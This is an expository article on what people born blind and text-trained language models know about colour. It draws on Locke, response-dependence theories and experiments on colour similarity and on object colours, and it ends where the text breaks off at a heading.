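# Colour knowledge in people born blind and in text-trained language models, and what it shows about possessing colour and moral concepts

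## What someone who has never seen colour could know about it

People born blind and language models trained only on text have never seen colour, yet both can answer many questions about it. Since the 1970s, psychologists have measured how well they can do this, and computer scientists have recently joined them. Philosophers asked much earlier whether anyone without the experience of colour can understand colour words at all. The answer also bears on moral words, because some philosophers explain them in the same way, with a feeling such as approval in place of the visual experience.

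### Locke's blind man

The best-known case comes from John Locke's *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding, Volume 2* (book III, chapter iv). A studious blind man who had tried hard to understand visible things, with the help of his books and friends, boasted one day that he now knew what scarlet was. When a friend asked him to explain, he answered that it was like the sound of a trumpet.

Locke gives no name or date for this man, and he uses the story to illustrate a conclusion he reaches by argument. He holds that to define a word is to show its meaning through several other words that are not synonyms of it. Each of these words brings an idea to mind, and the listener combines the ideas. Definition therefore works only for complex ideas, which have parts, and colours are among Locke's chief examples of simple ideas, which have none. A person can get the idea of scarlet only through the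 eyes. A blind man can learn from words what a statue is, because touch has already given him the idea of shape, but he cannot learn what a picture is. A sighted person who has never seen a rainbow can learn the word from a description of its shape, size, position and order of colours, but the same description, however exact, could not teach the word to a blind man.

Locke also argues that knowing what causes a sensation does not give someone the idea of it. Even if light consists of tiny globules striking the back of the eye, as followers of Descartes held, a blind man could understand globules and striking perfectly and be no nearer to the idea of light, just as the shape and motion of a blade give nobody the idea of the pain it causes. Locke thinks likeness can help more. Someone who has never tasted pineapple gets part of the way on hearing which familiar tastes it resembles. But this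 helps only people who already know some tastes, and a man born blind has no colours to start from. The trumpet comparison was an attempt to use a sound instead. Another sense can't easily supply a likeness, though, because colour has no counterpart in hearing or touch, as Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*.

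Philosophers draw from such cases the empiricist claim that nobody can have the concept of a colour without having experienced it. Psychologists have usually tested something slightly different, namely how much blind people understand about colour. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, take from Locke the example of a blind person who learns that marigolds are yellow, and says so, but thinks "yellow" names their texture. In the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021), Marina Bedny describes the common intuition that a blind person might pick up stray facts about marigolds and tomatoes but would miss any deeper understanding, and adds that her own group's findings point the other way. A blind person could do very well in these experiments without refuting Locke's thesis, which is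 about whether the word "scarlet" stands for the right idea in the speaker's mind.

His text does allow a blind person some knowledge of colour. A few paragraphs later, he writes that the general word "colour" signifies only those ideas that enter the mind through the eyes alone. A blind person can understand that description well enough to know what sort of thing scarlet is, though the man with the trumpet apparently did not know this.

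### Concepts explained by a response

Present-day philosophers often state the problem without Locke's theory of ideas. In 1989 Mark Johnston introduced the term "response-dependent" for concepts that we explain by way of a response which suitable people have in suitable conditions. The standard example is a biconditional, a statement of the form "if and only if":

*x is red if and only if x would look red to normal viewers in normal conditions.*

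The experience of something looking red, which is the response on the right-hand side of the biconditional, defines the concept. Philip Pettit (2005), in *Response-Dependence Theories*, adds two requirements. The biconditional must be knowable a priori, by reflecting on the concept without investigating red things. It must also be possible to say what the normal conditions are without describing them as whichever conditions make people get the colour right.

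Yates (2008), in *Response-Dependence*, shows why the second requirement matters by comparing red with square. A thing is square if and only if it looks square to people who can judge shapes accurately, in conditions good for judging shapes. Nobody could deny this, but it is trivial, and by that standard every perceptible property would be response-dependent. If we instead specify good light, a plain view and a viewer with average eyesight, the statement about squares may still be true, but only as a finding about human vision. An equally detailed statement about red still seems to follow from the concept itself. Crispin Wright's version, set out in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities*, requires a surface that is in full view, fairly still and not too far away. The light must be that of noon on a cloudy summer's day, outdoors and out of shadow, and the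 viewer must have ordinary eyesight and be paying attention. A square thing looks square in such conditions because it is square, but on this view things count as red because of how they look to us.

A person born blind can never have the defining experience. She can learn the biconditional, believe it, and collect evidence about its right-hand side by asking sighted people. But the phrase "look red" contains the word that needs explaining. A sighted child escapes this circularity when someone points at a tomato. For the blind learner, "looks red" seems to mean no more than "has the look, whatever it is, that sighted people call red". Wright's conditions do not help her, since they require the viewer to be competent with the colour concept already. The biconditional specifies which things are red and was never meant to explain how anyone acquires the concept.

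How much she is missing depends partly on what redness is, and Pettit distinguishes two theories. On Johnston's, redness is the disposition to look red, so the experience of seeing red is part of what redness is. On the theory that Pettit and Frank Jackson prefer, "red" may name an ordinary physical property, such as a particular profile of reflected light, and the look explains only how that property got its name. A blind physicist could then study redness itself as well as anyone. What a person needs in order to possess the concept is a separate question, on which philosophers have several competing theories.

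Yates considers a parallel proposal about morals, that a thing is good if and only if it is disposed to cause moral approval in normal observers under normal conditions. If that is right, someone who doesn't feel moral approval would be in roughly the same position with "good" as a blind person is with "red".

### Five kinds of colour knowledge

"Knowing about colour" can mean at least five things, and a person may have some of them without the others.

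- Colour similarity structure is the pattern of which colours are more alike and which less. A person who knows it can say that red is closer to orange than to green.
- Object-colour knowledge is knowing which colour a kind of thing usually has: that bananas are yellow, or polar bears white.
- Causal understanding of colour is knowing why things have their colours, and how far a colour will hold across things of one kind. Two stop signs are more likely to match than two cars, because a stop sign needs its colour to do its job.
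- Recognition by sight is being able to pick out red things by looking at them. Philosophers call any ability to pick out instances of a property by perceiving them a recognitional capacity.
- Knowing what a colour looks like is the knowledge that a person is supposed to gain by having the experience.

Someone who has never seen colour could know what colours things are, how similar colours are to one another, and why the colours of things vary as they do. One person could memorise the colours of five hundred animals without knowing whether yellow is closer to orange or to blue, and another could know the order of the colours without having heard that flamingos are pink. Neither person would thereby know why paint colours vary from car to car. All three kinds of knowledge can be put into words, so experimenters can test them in people born blind, who turn out to know a great deal about colour,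 though more of some kinds than others.

Blind people cannot recognise colours by sight. Banks, Borghi and colleagues (2023), in *Consensus Paper*, give the example of matching a shirt to a pair of trousers, which is easy for sighted people but impossible by touch, smell or taste. With a talking detector that names the colour in front of it, a blind person can sort laundry correctly, but she identifies each colour by hearing its name.

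It is less clear whether someone who has never seen colour could know what a colour looks like. The usual illustration is Frank Jackson's 1982 thought experiment, recounted in *Thought and Experience*. Mary has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned everything about colour and colour vision that books, lectures and black-and-white television can teach her. She knows in full how colours resemble one another, which colours objects have and what causes colour, yet it seems that she does not know what it is like to see red. Jackson used the case to argue that some facts are not physical. Many philosophers who reject that conclusion accept a more modest one, that nobody can possess some colour concepts without the relevant experience.

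Philosophers disagree about how much Mary is missing. Johnston, in *How To Speak of The Colors*, reports Galen Strawson's view that colour words stand for properties whose entire nature is revealed to anyone who sees them. If Strawson is right, Mary doesn't know what red is, despite all her scientific knowledge. David Hilbert regards a very similar view as a fallacy that philosophers have wrongly attributed to common sense. Someone who agrees with Hilbert can say that Mary knows what red is but lacks one way of encountering it.

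### People born blind and text-trained models

In research on colour, congenitally blind people are those who have been without sight since birth or the first months of life and have at most a faint perception of light. The studies also restrict the cause of blindness. Hauptman and colleagues accepted only participants whose blindness came from the eyes or from the optic nerve before the point where the two nerves meet, and excluded blindness due to brain damage. Brain damage might also affect language or reasoning, which would make an odd answer about colour hard to interpret. Colour-blind people are a different case because they see colours, only fewer of them.

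Hauptman and colleagues tested only 19 congenitally blind adults and Kim and colleagues only 20, both at conventions of the National Federation of the Blind, an American membership organisation. The blind participants in the earlier study averaged 15.5 years of education, and the researchers matched the sighted group to them. Matching makes the comparison between the groups fair, but it doesn't make convention-goers with several years of college typical of blind people in general, and they may well have heard and read more about colour than most.

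Some studies include a third group, the late-blind, who lost their sight after years of seeing. Gloria Marmor's 1978 experiment, described in The American Scholar's *Describing a Visual World Without Vision*, compared people blind since infancy with people blinded later in life and with the sighted. Like people born blind, the late-blind cannot check a colour by looking and depend on what others tell them. If people born blind differ from the sighted in some judgement and the late-blind do not, the likely reason is that the late-blind once saw colours. If both blind groups differ from the sighted in the same way, their current lack of sight is the better explanation.

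The other learner is the text-trained language model, a neural network that learns from an enormous body of writing to predict the next piece of a text from what comes before it. "Text-trained" here means that it was trained only on writing, with no images. Such a model is further from colour than any blind person in one respect, because it has only words. People born blind also have touch and hearing, as *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025) notes, so they know objects, surfaces and warmth at first hand. The model is better placed in another respect, because it has processed far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

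Most leading models of 2026 were trained on images as well as text. They cannot serve as the test case, because whatever they get right about colour might come from the pictures. Older and smaller models are often safer evidence, but even a model described as "text-only" needs checking. Hauptman and colleagues describe the version of GPT-4 they tested as trained exclusively on text, but OpenAI presented GPT-4 in 2023 as a model that also accepts images, and has never published its training data. "Text-only" may therefore describe the questions the researchers typed in but not the model's training.

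### Measuring which colours are alike

Strong colours form a ring, called the hue circle, when each is placed next to the ones it most resembles: red, orange, yellow, green, blue, purple, and back to red. They form a ring because of how human vision works. Ordered by wavelength, the colours of the rainbow form a line, with red at one end and violet at the other. Red and violet look rather similar to people who see them, but someone who knew only the wavelengths would conclude that they are the least alike of all.

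Researchers test whether a person knows this structure by asking how similar pairs of colours are. Marmor gave each participant 36 cards, one for every pair of nine colour words, to rank by similarity. Researchers put the answers in a table, and multidimensional scaling turns the table into a map on which similar colours lie close together. Here is an invented table for four colours, in which a higher number means two colours are less alike.

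| | Red | Orange | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Orange | 3 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Green | 5 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Blue | 4 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

These four colours can't be placed on a straight line so that their distances match the table. If red and orange are 3 apart, and orange and green are 4 apart, then red and green would have to be either 7 or 1 apart on a line, but in the table they are 5 apart. The distances do fit on a flat map. If red is at (0, 0) and orange at (3, 0), then green, which is 5 from red and 4 from orange, can go at (3, 4). Blue is 4 from red, 5 from orange and 3 from green, so it must go at (0, 4). The colours are then the corners of a rectangle, and a circle drawn through them passes through red, orange, green and blue in the same order as the hue circle, even though nobody mentioned a circle to the person who filled in the table.

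Real answers never fit a map exactly, so the computer looks for the positions whose distances come closest to those in the table or, in a common variant, best preserve the table's order from most to least alike. Turning or flipping the whole map doesn't change the distances, so green could equally have gone at (3, −4), with blue at (0, −4).

Comparing two people, or a person and a model, calls for a single number. Most of these studies use Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, which ignores the size of the judgements and looks only at their order. Suppose one judge orders the six pairs from most to least alike as red–orange, green–blue, orange–green, red–blue, red–green, orange–blue, and a second judge agrees except for swapping green–blue with orange–green. With *n* pairs, and *d* the difference between the two ranks that a pair receives,

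ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 2) / (6 × 35) ≈ 0.94.

The correlation is 1 for identical orders, −1 for exactly opposite orders, and near 0 for unrelated ones. (Tied ranks need a slightly different calculation.) A middling value is hard to interpret on its own, because sighted people do not fully agree with one another either. Kim and colleagues therefore also correlate each sighted participant with the rest of the sighted group, which shows how much agreement it is reasonable to expect from anyone.

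Their study also shows how the same arithmetic can measure different kinds of knowledge. They asked people to sort 30 animal names into piles by colour, and counted how often each pair of animals landed in the same pile. The resulting similarity table compares animals rather than colours. Someone who knows exactly how white relates to grey could still do badly because they don't know that swans and polar bears are both white. The task measures object-colour knowledge, so a low score is no evidence about colour similarity structure.

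For language models researchers often use a fixed standard in place of human judges. CIELAB, which the International Commission on Illumination adopted in 1976, is a perceptual colour space: it gives every colour three coordinates, *L*\* for lightness, *a*\* for the direction from green to red and *b*\* for the direction from blue to yellow. The difference between two colours is the ordinary straight-line distance,

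Δ*E* = √((Δ*L*\*)² + (Δ*a*\*)² + (Δ*b*\*)²),

and the designers chose the coordinates so that equal distances would look like roughly equal differences. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) is a recent example of its use. There are alternatives, and *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) lists among them people's own similarity judgements and the overlapping categories into which they sort colours when naming them.

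CIELAB measures colour samples, but a text-trained model has only colour words, so somebody has to choose a sample for each word. The choice can matter a good deal. If the samples are the colours that web browsers display for the four words in the table, red is about 61 units from orange and 133 from green, as one would expect. But the browser's blue is so intense that it is about 206 units from green. This puts green closer to red than to blue, although most people would say green looks more like blue.

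## How people born blind judge which colours are alike

Researchers ask sighted people and people born blind about the same colour words and compare their answers, so they do not need to choose a colour sample for each word. Two experiments in the 1970s used almost the same task but gave opposite results.

### Two clusters in place of a circle

Roger Shepard and Lynn Cooper presented the earlier experiment at a symposium in 1975 and published it in 1992 as *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted*. They used nine colour names: red, orange, gold, yellow, green, turquoise, blue, purple and violet. Each participant ranked all 36 pairs from most to least alike. According to Marmor's *Age at Onset of Blindness and the Development of the Semantics of Color Names* (1978), the 1975 version included 14 people with normal vision, 11 colour-blind people and 6 adults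 blind from birth.

The sighted participants' answers formed a hue circle, with the nine names in the order listed above. The six blind adults' answers formed two loose clusters, one of red, orange, yellow and gold and the other of green, turquoise, blue, purple and violet, with hardly any order inside either. Someone who answers this way knows that orange is more like red than like blue, but may not know that turquoise comes between green and blue. The blind adults also differed a good deal from one another. Shepard and Cooper add in the 1992 publication that every totally blind participant fell outside the range of people with normal colour vision, though some overlapped with the colour-blind.

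The colour-blind participants did the task both with names and with actual colours. With only the names, the rankings of everyone who had any colour vision gave the circle. With the colours themselves, the normally sighted participants' rankings gave the same circle, but the colour-blind participants' circle collapsed along the line from red to green. A red-green colour-blind man may therefore rank "red" and "green" as very different while the two samples look much alike to him. Later research on people with strong red-green colour blindness reproduced both results. When those researchers showed each colour together with its name, the map was halfway between the one from names alone and the one from colours alone. Seeing the colours evidently drew people away from answers they could have given from the names.

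Shepard and Cooper held that people use a single mental representation of colour to judge both colour names and the colours they see. In *Semantic and Perceptual Representations of Color*, Sayim and Jameson (2005) argue that the colour-blind results are evidence against this, because someone whose colour words form a circle while the colours she sees do not must have two representations and some way of matching words to appearances. Their own experiment suggests that people do this matching inconsistently. They had 47 people name a reddish tile twice within about three minutes, with different tiles around it each time. Only 21 per cent used the same name both times, and 68 per cent switched to an entirely different one. If there are two representations, ranking colour names requires only the verbal one, so a person born blind could in principle do it as well as anyone.

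Shepard and Cooper also tested a rod monochromat, a person who sees only in shades of light and dark because the retinal cells that colour vision depends on do not work. This participant ranked the colour names roughly as people with normal colour vision did, which makes the blind adults' results harder to explain. Marmor reports that in 1975 Shepard and Cooper had suggested that people who have never seen any colours fail to take in most of what language implies about how colours are related. Yet the rod monochromat had never seen any either. This is one person, but the case suggests that something besides the lack of colour may have hampered the six blind adults. A rod monochromat, unlike a blind person, can follow other people's pointing and see that yellow things tend to be light and violet things dark.

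### Marmor's three groups

Marmor recruited 48 students from colleges in and around New York, 16 each for her born-blind, late-blind and sighted groups. The students born blind had been diagnosed as totally blind by the age of six months. The late-blind students had lost their sight between the ages of 6 and 30, at about 15 on average. All three groups averaged between 113 and 115 on the verbal part of a standard intelligence test.

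The cards, in print or braille, used the same nine colour names as Shepard and Cooper. Marmor told the students to treat two colours as similar if they blend into each other. She explained that white blends through grey into black, so white is more like grey than like black. After practising with ratings from 1 to 9, each student picked out the seven or eight most similar pairs and the seven or eight least similar, divided the rest into three piles, and then ranked the pairs within every pile. Combining the piles gave a ranking of all 36 pairs.

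Marmor analysed each group's rankings with a scaling program called INDSCAL, which fits one map to the whole group but stretches or shrinks it along its axes for each person. All three maps showed the hue circle. The circle from the students born blind differed only in that two pairs of neighbours were swapped, gold with yellow and purple with violet. Scaling programs start from a guess and can get stuck near it, so Marmor also ran the blind students' data starting from the positions that Shepard and Cooper had reported, and got the same circle.

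The maps looked alike but did not fit people's answers equally well. Marmor measured fit as the share of variance explained, where 1 is a perfect fit. This is the squared correlation between the distances in people's answers and those on the map.

| | Born blind | Late-blind | Sighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by a flat map | .44 | .72 | .79 |
| Variance explained by a straight line | .27 | .48 | .55 |
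| People with more than half their variance explained | 7 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| People with more than a third explained | 10 of 16 | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Best and worst individual fit | .83 and .08 | .79 and .38 | .87 and .66 |
| Correlation between fit and verbal IQ | .65 | .46 | .76 |

Giving the map more dimensions raised the figure for the students born blind only a little, to .58 with four, so they do not seem to have shared a more complex arrangement of colours that two dimensions could not show. They differed from one another far more than the sighted students did. The best-fitting blind student matched the blind group's map about as well as the best-fitting sighted student matched the sighted group's, but another blind student's answers had almost nothing in common with the group's. Of the six maps Marmor made from individual students' answers, that student's fitted worst,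 so the student probably wasn't following a consistent private scheme either.

In all three groups, the judgements of students with higher verbal scores fitted the map better. The link was strongest among the sighted students, who presumably all knew what orange and turquoise look like. Ordering 36 pairs consistently is hard, and some of the variation in fit probably reflects how well students handled the task. This can't by itself explain the gap between the groups, since their average verbal scores were nearly equal. But the task may well be harder for someone who has to reason out an answer that a sighted person can picture.

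A student could also have produced a good ranking by reciting the rainbow. Marmor therefore asked everyone afterwards how they had ranked the colours, and whether they had thought of the rainbow, the colour wheel or a mnemonic such as "Roy G. Biv". Of the students born blind, five said they had used such an aid, ten said it had not occurred to them, and one gave an unclear answer. A circle fitted the averaged rankings of the five and the ten about equally well. Reciting the rainbow would not have been quite enough, because it puts red and violet at opposite ends.

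This check depends on people's memories of their own thinking, and someone may learn the order of the colours at school without later noticing that she is using it. A few of the blind students mentioned science lessons on the spectrum, but the group mostly said they had learned about colours from chance conversations about things like rubies and sunsets, and from talk about how to dress for sighted people.

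### Why the two experiments disagree

Marmor concluded that people born blind had shown a knowledge of colour relations "almost as precise as that of the sighted". Her figures support this for some of her blind students but not others, and when people vary that much, a sample of six can easily mislead. If someone picked six of her 16 blind students at random, there would be about a 45 per cent chance that at most two came from the seven whose answers fitted the map well. The answers of the other four or more could then easily obscure the circle.

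Chance is a weaker explanation for why all of Shepard and Cooper's blind participants fell outside the normal range. A random draw of the same number from Marmor's blind participants would miss all seven who passed Marmor's test only about once in 95 times. But the normal range is probably a stricter test. Marmor's seven needed to have half their variance explained, and even the worst-fitting sighted student reached .66.

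The participants in the two studies may also have differed in relevant ways. Marmor points out that Shepard and Cooper did not report ages, and that people born blind may keep learning about colour words for many years. Her own participants were college students with above-average verbal scores, and verbal scores made a difference in her task. Her instructions could also have helped them. A person can learn from talk about paint that blue blends through turquoise into green, and rank pairs of colours accordingly, without knowing how alike the colours look. Marmor describes her procedure as similar to the earlier one, but even a small change in how the experimenter explained "similar" might have changed the answers. She did not claim to know why the results disagreed, and called for more research.

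Pooling people's answers can also mislead, because the combined answers can form a colour circle that no one in the group knows. Suppose two imaginary people, Ann and Ben, judge how different red, orange, green and blue are from one another. Ann knows only that red and orange are warm colours and that green and blue are cool. Ben knows only that painters need yellow to make orange and green, but not red or blue.

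| Pair | Ann | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red–orange | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Green–blue | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Orange–green | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Red–blue | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Red–green | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Orange–blue | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |

The averages put the six pairs in the same order as the invented table that gave a rectangle in the previous section, so a scaling method that uses only the order would place the colours in the same ring. But Ann thinks orange is no more like green than like blue, and Ben can't tell red from blue.

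Marmor saw this danger and argued that her circle was not an artefact, because many individuals fitted it well. That answers much of the worry but not all of it, because INDSCAL can shrink the map along an axis to fit each person's answers. If one axis ran from warm to cool, INDSCAL could shrink the other to nothing for Ann, and she would fit the map perfectly. A high individual score therefore shows that someone's answers agree with the map, but perhaps along only one axis. Agreement along one axis would not necessarily distinguish a blind person from sighted people, some of whom also judge colours mainly along a single dimension.

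### Temperature, pitch and "redder than"

In a thesis project at the University of Auckland, blind adults arranged colours somewhat as Ann does. Five groups gave numerical estimates of how far apart pairs of colours were: adults born blind, late-blind adults, young people born blind, sighted adults, and sighted young people. The estimates from the two groups of blind adults produced similar maps, and the thesis interprets the maps as sorting colours by temperature. A scaling program does not label its axes, so "temperature" is an interpretation of the colours' positions. That interpretation agrees with the warm and cool clusters of 1975, and blind people know warmth at first hand.

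Two of the thesis's other findings are hard to reconcile with Marmor's. Her late-blind students judged colours almost as the sighted did, whereas the late-blind adults in Auckland resembled the adults born blind. The thesis suggests that visual memories fade after sight is lost. Marmor's late-blind students were 26 on average and had been blind for only about a decade, so perhaps their memories had not faded yet. The young people born blind produced a map much like that of sighted people their own age, the opposite of what we would expect if knowledge of colour words built up slowly over the years. The thesis attributes this to language and to the way the brain adapts to blindness, but adults born blind have had both for longer.

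The best-known recent comparison is *Colour envisioned* (Saysani, Corballis and Corballis, 2018). *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* (Ostarek and Bottini, 2021), a review of research on whether thinking depends on the senses, cites it as evidence that some people born blind know which colours are alike. Multidimensional scaling of these people's similarity ratings produced the same colour wheel as sighted people's ratings do.

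A year later, Saysani (2019), in *How the Blind Hear Colour*, tested something closer to the comparison Locke's blind man made. Participants matched tones of different pitch to named colours. People born blind chose much as sighted people did, except that they did not distinguish red from green. They have evidently picked up some of the same links between colours and sounds. But pitch runs in a line from low to high, so a task like this can't show whether anyone knows that colours form a ring.

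Bedny and Kim (2020), in *Redder reds, redder purples, but not redder blues*, asked 20 people born blind and 15 sighted people how natural it sounded to say that one object is redder than another. Calling one red mug redder than another sounds natural, while calling a red mug redder than a blue one sounds odd. Calling a red mug redder than a purple one falls in between, because purple is partly like red. Both groups' ratings followed this order, so the blind participants must have known that purple is closer to red than blue is, and have applied that knowledge in a task that never asked how similar two colours were. However, colour similarity affected the sighted group's ratings more. The task also has only three levels of similarity, so people could do well on it without knowing the order of all nine of Marmor's colours.

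Even where blind and sighted people give the same answers, they may reach them differently. Bottini, Ferraro and colleagues (2020), in *Brain Regions Involved in Conceptual Retrieval in Sighted and Blind People*, scanned the brains of sighted people and people born blind while they listened to colour words. They measured adaptation, the tendency of a brain region to respond less when it has just processed something similar. In sighted people, hearing the names of two similar colours produced adaptation at the back of the brain, in areas that process visual features. In people born blind, the effect was stronger in the temporal lobes, which the researchers take as a sign that they rely more on the meanings of words. These results fit the view that sighted people use something like an image of the two colours while blind people use what they have learned about the names, but brain scans cannot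 show that either group needs these regions to make the judgement.

Between 2024 and 2026, nobody seems to have repeated the similarity task with a new group of people born blind. The nearest recent work concerns people who can see but have no colour vision, like Shepard and Cooper's rod monochromat. *Exploring touch-colour associations in achromatopsia* (2025) describes one such person, M.S., who matched textures to colours. M.S.'s choices were much like those of 17 people with typical colour vision when the options were colour words, but not when they were coloured patches. *Non-visual colour* reports interviews with 11 people without colour vision, only two of them born blind. All knew a good deal about colours and had opinions about them, though colour was more abstract to those who had never seen it. Interviews like these can't show whether a person would judge purple and violet to be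 alike.

Other researchers often simplify the findings on colour similarity when they cite them. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), for example, credits "the congenitally blind" in general with a striking understanding of colour similarity. Marmor's data support that claim for her blind group on average and for perhaps half of its members. The sighted students all agreed closely with their group's colour circle, but for six of the 16 students born blind, the blind group's circle explained less than a third of the variance in their judgements. Some people born blind know how colours are related about as well as sighted people do, so sight is not necessary for this knowledge. But many people born blind acquire only part of what nearly all sighted people learn, often little more than the division into warm and cool colours.

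## What people born blind know about the colours of things

Someone who knows that orange lies between red and yellow still has to learn that carrots are orange. Sighted people learn most such facts by looking, while people born blind have to hear them from others or infer them from what else they know. The two groups give different answers about the colours of many common animals and objects, but they agree much more about why things have the colours they do.

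### Sorting animals

The gap in colour knowledge between blind and sighted people is widest for animals. Kim and colleagues had 20 people born blind and 20 sighted people sort 30 animal names in separate rounds by colour, body outline and skin texture. After each round, the participants described their piles in their own words.

From the sighted participants' descriptions, the researchers calculated how easily people can put each feature into words. They used Simpson's Diversity Index, which for each animal is

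*D* = Σ*n*ᵢ(*n*ᵢ − 1) / (*N*(*N* − 1)),

where *N* is the total number of words that participants used and *n*ᵢ is the number of times they used the *i*th word. The result is the chance that two words drawn at random from the collection are the same. Suppose ten people each give one word for the pile that has the swan in it, and seven say "white", two "pale" and one "snowy". Then *D* is (7 × 6 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 0) / (10 × 9), or about .49. It would be 1 if all ten had said "white", and 0 if no two had said the same thing.

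| | Shape | Skin texture | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the two groups' combined sortings | .81 | .77 | .35 |
| Average sighted person with the other sighted people | .60 | .74 | .53 |
| Average blind person with the sighted group | .46 | .44 | .12 |
| Average blind person with the other blind people | .46 | .51 | .18 |
| How easily sighted people describe it (*D*) | .11 | .17 | .47 |

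Squaring the correlations in the top row shows that the groups shared about 66 per cent of the variance for shape, 59 per cent for texture and only 12 per cent for colour. Sighted participants made a white pile with the polar bear, sheep and swan, a pink one with the pig and flamingo, and a black-and-white one with the killer whale, panda, skunk and zebra. The blind participants' answers produced no such piles. Nor did blind participants share a scheme of their own, since they agreed with one another hardly more than with the sighted. Some of them sorted by shape and texture just as sighted people do, but none did so for colour.

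People born blind did best on animals' shape and worst on their colour, the opposite of what we would expect if they learned what animals look like mainly by remembering what sighted people tell them. In that case they should know most about whatever is easiest to describe, and colour was easier to describe than shape. Sighted people needed only a word or two for each of their colour piles, and about 90 per cent of them used the same few labels. Their descriptions of shape were long, varied a good deal, and often mentioned features, such as having four legs, that fitted several piles.

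Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Anyone who has heard that a robin is a bird can work out that it has wings and feathers. The best evidence is that blind people make the mistakes such reasoning would produce. In a separate task, the researchers asked whether various animals have scales, feathers, skin or fur. Ninety per cent of the blind participants said that pigeons have feathers, but half said that hippos have fur and 45 per cent said the same of rhinos, as one might expect of mammals. Nearly all the sighted participants said that both have skin. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe has the most different shape, most sighted people chose the parrot, while most blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Inference was occasionally more accurate than sight. More than half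 of the blind participants correctly said that sharks have scales, as fish generally do, while most of the sighted participants said they have skin, probably because a shark's scales are too fine to see easily.

This sort of inference is of little use for colour, because animals of the same kind can differ widely in colour, as swans, crows and other birds do. The blind participants, unlike the sighted, tended to put related animals in the same colour pile, but the tendency was weak (a correlation of .21 with evolutionary relatedness, against about .5 for shape and texture). They seem to have known that relatedness is a weaker guide to colour than to shape.

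The argument against learning from descriptions has a gap, however. The index measures how well sighted people describe a colour when asked, but they may rarely do so unasked. If hardly anyone mentions the colour of pigeons, a blind listener could remember every description she hears and still not know it. Kim and colleagues say only that they know of no evidence that people talk less about animals' colours than about their shapes. An exchange of letters about their study discussed the related question of what could be learned from which words occur together. The result for shape is stronger evidence against learning from descriptions. Sighted people describe shapes badly, so their descriptions can't be the main source of what blind people know about animals' shapes, though touching pets and toy animals may have helped.

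Locke contrasted colour with shape, which a blind person can feel. His contrast suggests a different explanation, that a blind person who hears that polar bears are white can only connect one word with another. Kim and colleagues admit that their results don't rule this out. They reply that blind people learn a good deal about colour and other purely visual matters, so whatever makes animal colours hard to learn doesn't make everything about colour hard to learn.

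The blind participants also knew these animals less well in general. They rated the animals' familiarity at 2.6 on average on a four-point scale, against 3.3 for the sighted. They differed from the sighted when sorting the animals by what they eat, which doesn't directly involve appearance. The average blind person's sorting correlated at .36 with the sighted group's, and the average sighted person's at .57. Some of the gap for colour may therefore come from having learned less about wild animals. But this can't explain most of the gap, because it was about twice as large as the gap for diet, and the groups did not differ reliably on where the animals live.

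### Knowing a colour without using it

Few people, blind or sighted, have much contact with hippos. Fruit and vegetables are a fairer test, because blind people buy, peel and eat them as often as anyone else. In *Effect of congenital blindness on the semantic representation of some everyday concepts* (2007), Connolly, Gleitman and Thompson-Schill used them to study both whether blind people know the colours of things and whether that knowledge affects how they think about those things.

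Participants heard the names of three fruits or vegetables and picked the odd one out. The American Scholar gives the example of a banana, a pineapple and a lime. Someone who thinks of colour is likely to pick the lime, because the other two are yellow, but one could also pick the banana, because it is the only one that people peel by hand, or the pineapple, because it is by far the largest. The instructions did not specify which features to use, so the answers show which features came to mind or seemed important.

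The two groups' judgements were very similar overall, with correlations above .88, but blind participants were less likely to use colour. Speed, Poort and colleagues (2025), summarising the experiment in *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, report that most blind participants named the colours of fruit and vegetables very accurately, although a small subset did not. Ignorance does not explain the difference, because even the blind participants who knew the colours were less inclined to use them, according to Kim and colleagues. The groups did not differ on household items.

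One interpretation is that yellow is part of a sighted person's concept of a banana, while for a blind person it is a separate fact about bananas, like the name of a country that grows them. Sighted shoppers use colour to find bananas and judge whether they are ripe, whereas blind shoppers use shape, firmness and smell, and may need the word "yellow" only in conversation. The results are also compatible with a weaker interpretation, that a blind person may include colour in her concept but find other features more relevant when nobody has told her what kind of similarity to judge. Under either interpretation, she can name a colour correctly without relying on it as a sighted person does.

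Speed and colleagues' own experiment is consistent with this. They asked 17 Dutch people who had been blind from birth or early childhood, and 17 sighted people, how strongly people experience various things through each sense. On a scale from 0 to 5, ratings for sight averaged 4.1 in the blind group and 4.4 in the sighted group, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The blind group's ratings for touch were clearly higher, at 3.4 against 2.7. The blind participants evidently knew which things other people know by sight. But because the question was about people in general, their ratings for sight do not measure how much they themselves use visual facts.

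### What has a colour at all

Children born blind start using colour words at about the same age as other children. Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied one of them, a girl they called Kelli, for *Language and Experience* (1985). At four, Kelli knew that her dog was golden, milk was white and grass was green. But a child could memorise these facts one by one without knowing what sort of thing a colour is. She might think, like the blind person in Locke's marigold example, that the words stood for textures.

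Kelli, however, knew that physical objects have colours, that mental things such as ideas do not, and that people can find out an object's colour only by looking. Locke allowed that a blind person could have this general understanding of "colour", and Kelli reached it very young, without anyone giving her a philosopher's definition.

Adults born blind also understand that the colour word people choose depends on who will be looking, and when. In one experiment, 20 people born blind and 15 sighted people heard about invented objects that were one colour on the inside and another on the outside, or one colour by day and another at night. They then chose one of the two colour words for each object. Both groups normally picked the outside or daytime colour, but tended to switch to the night-time colour when the object was meant for use at night. Because the objects were invented, nobody could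 have answered by remembering their colours.

### Which things match

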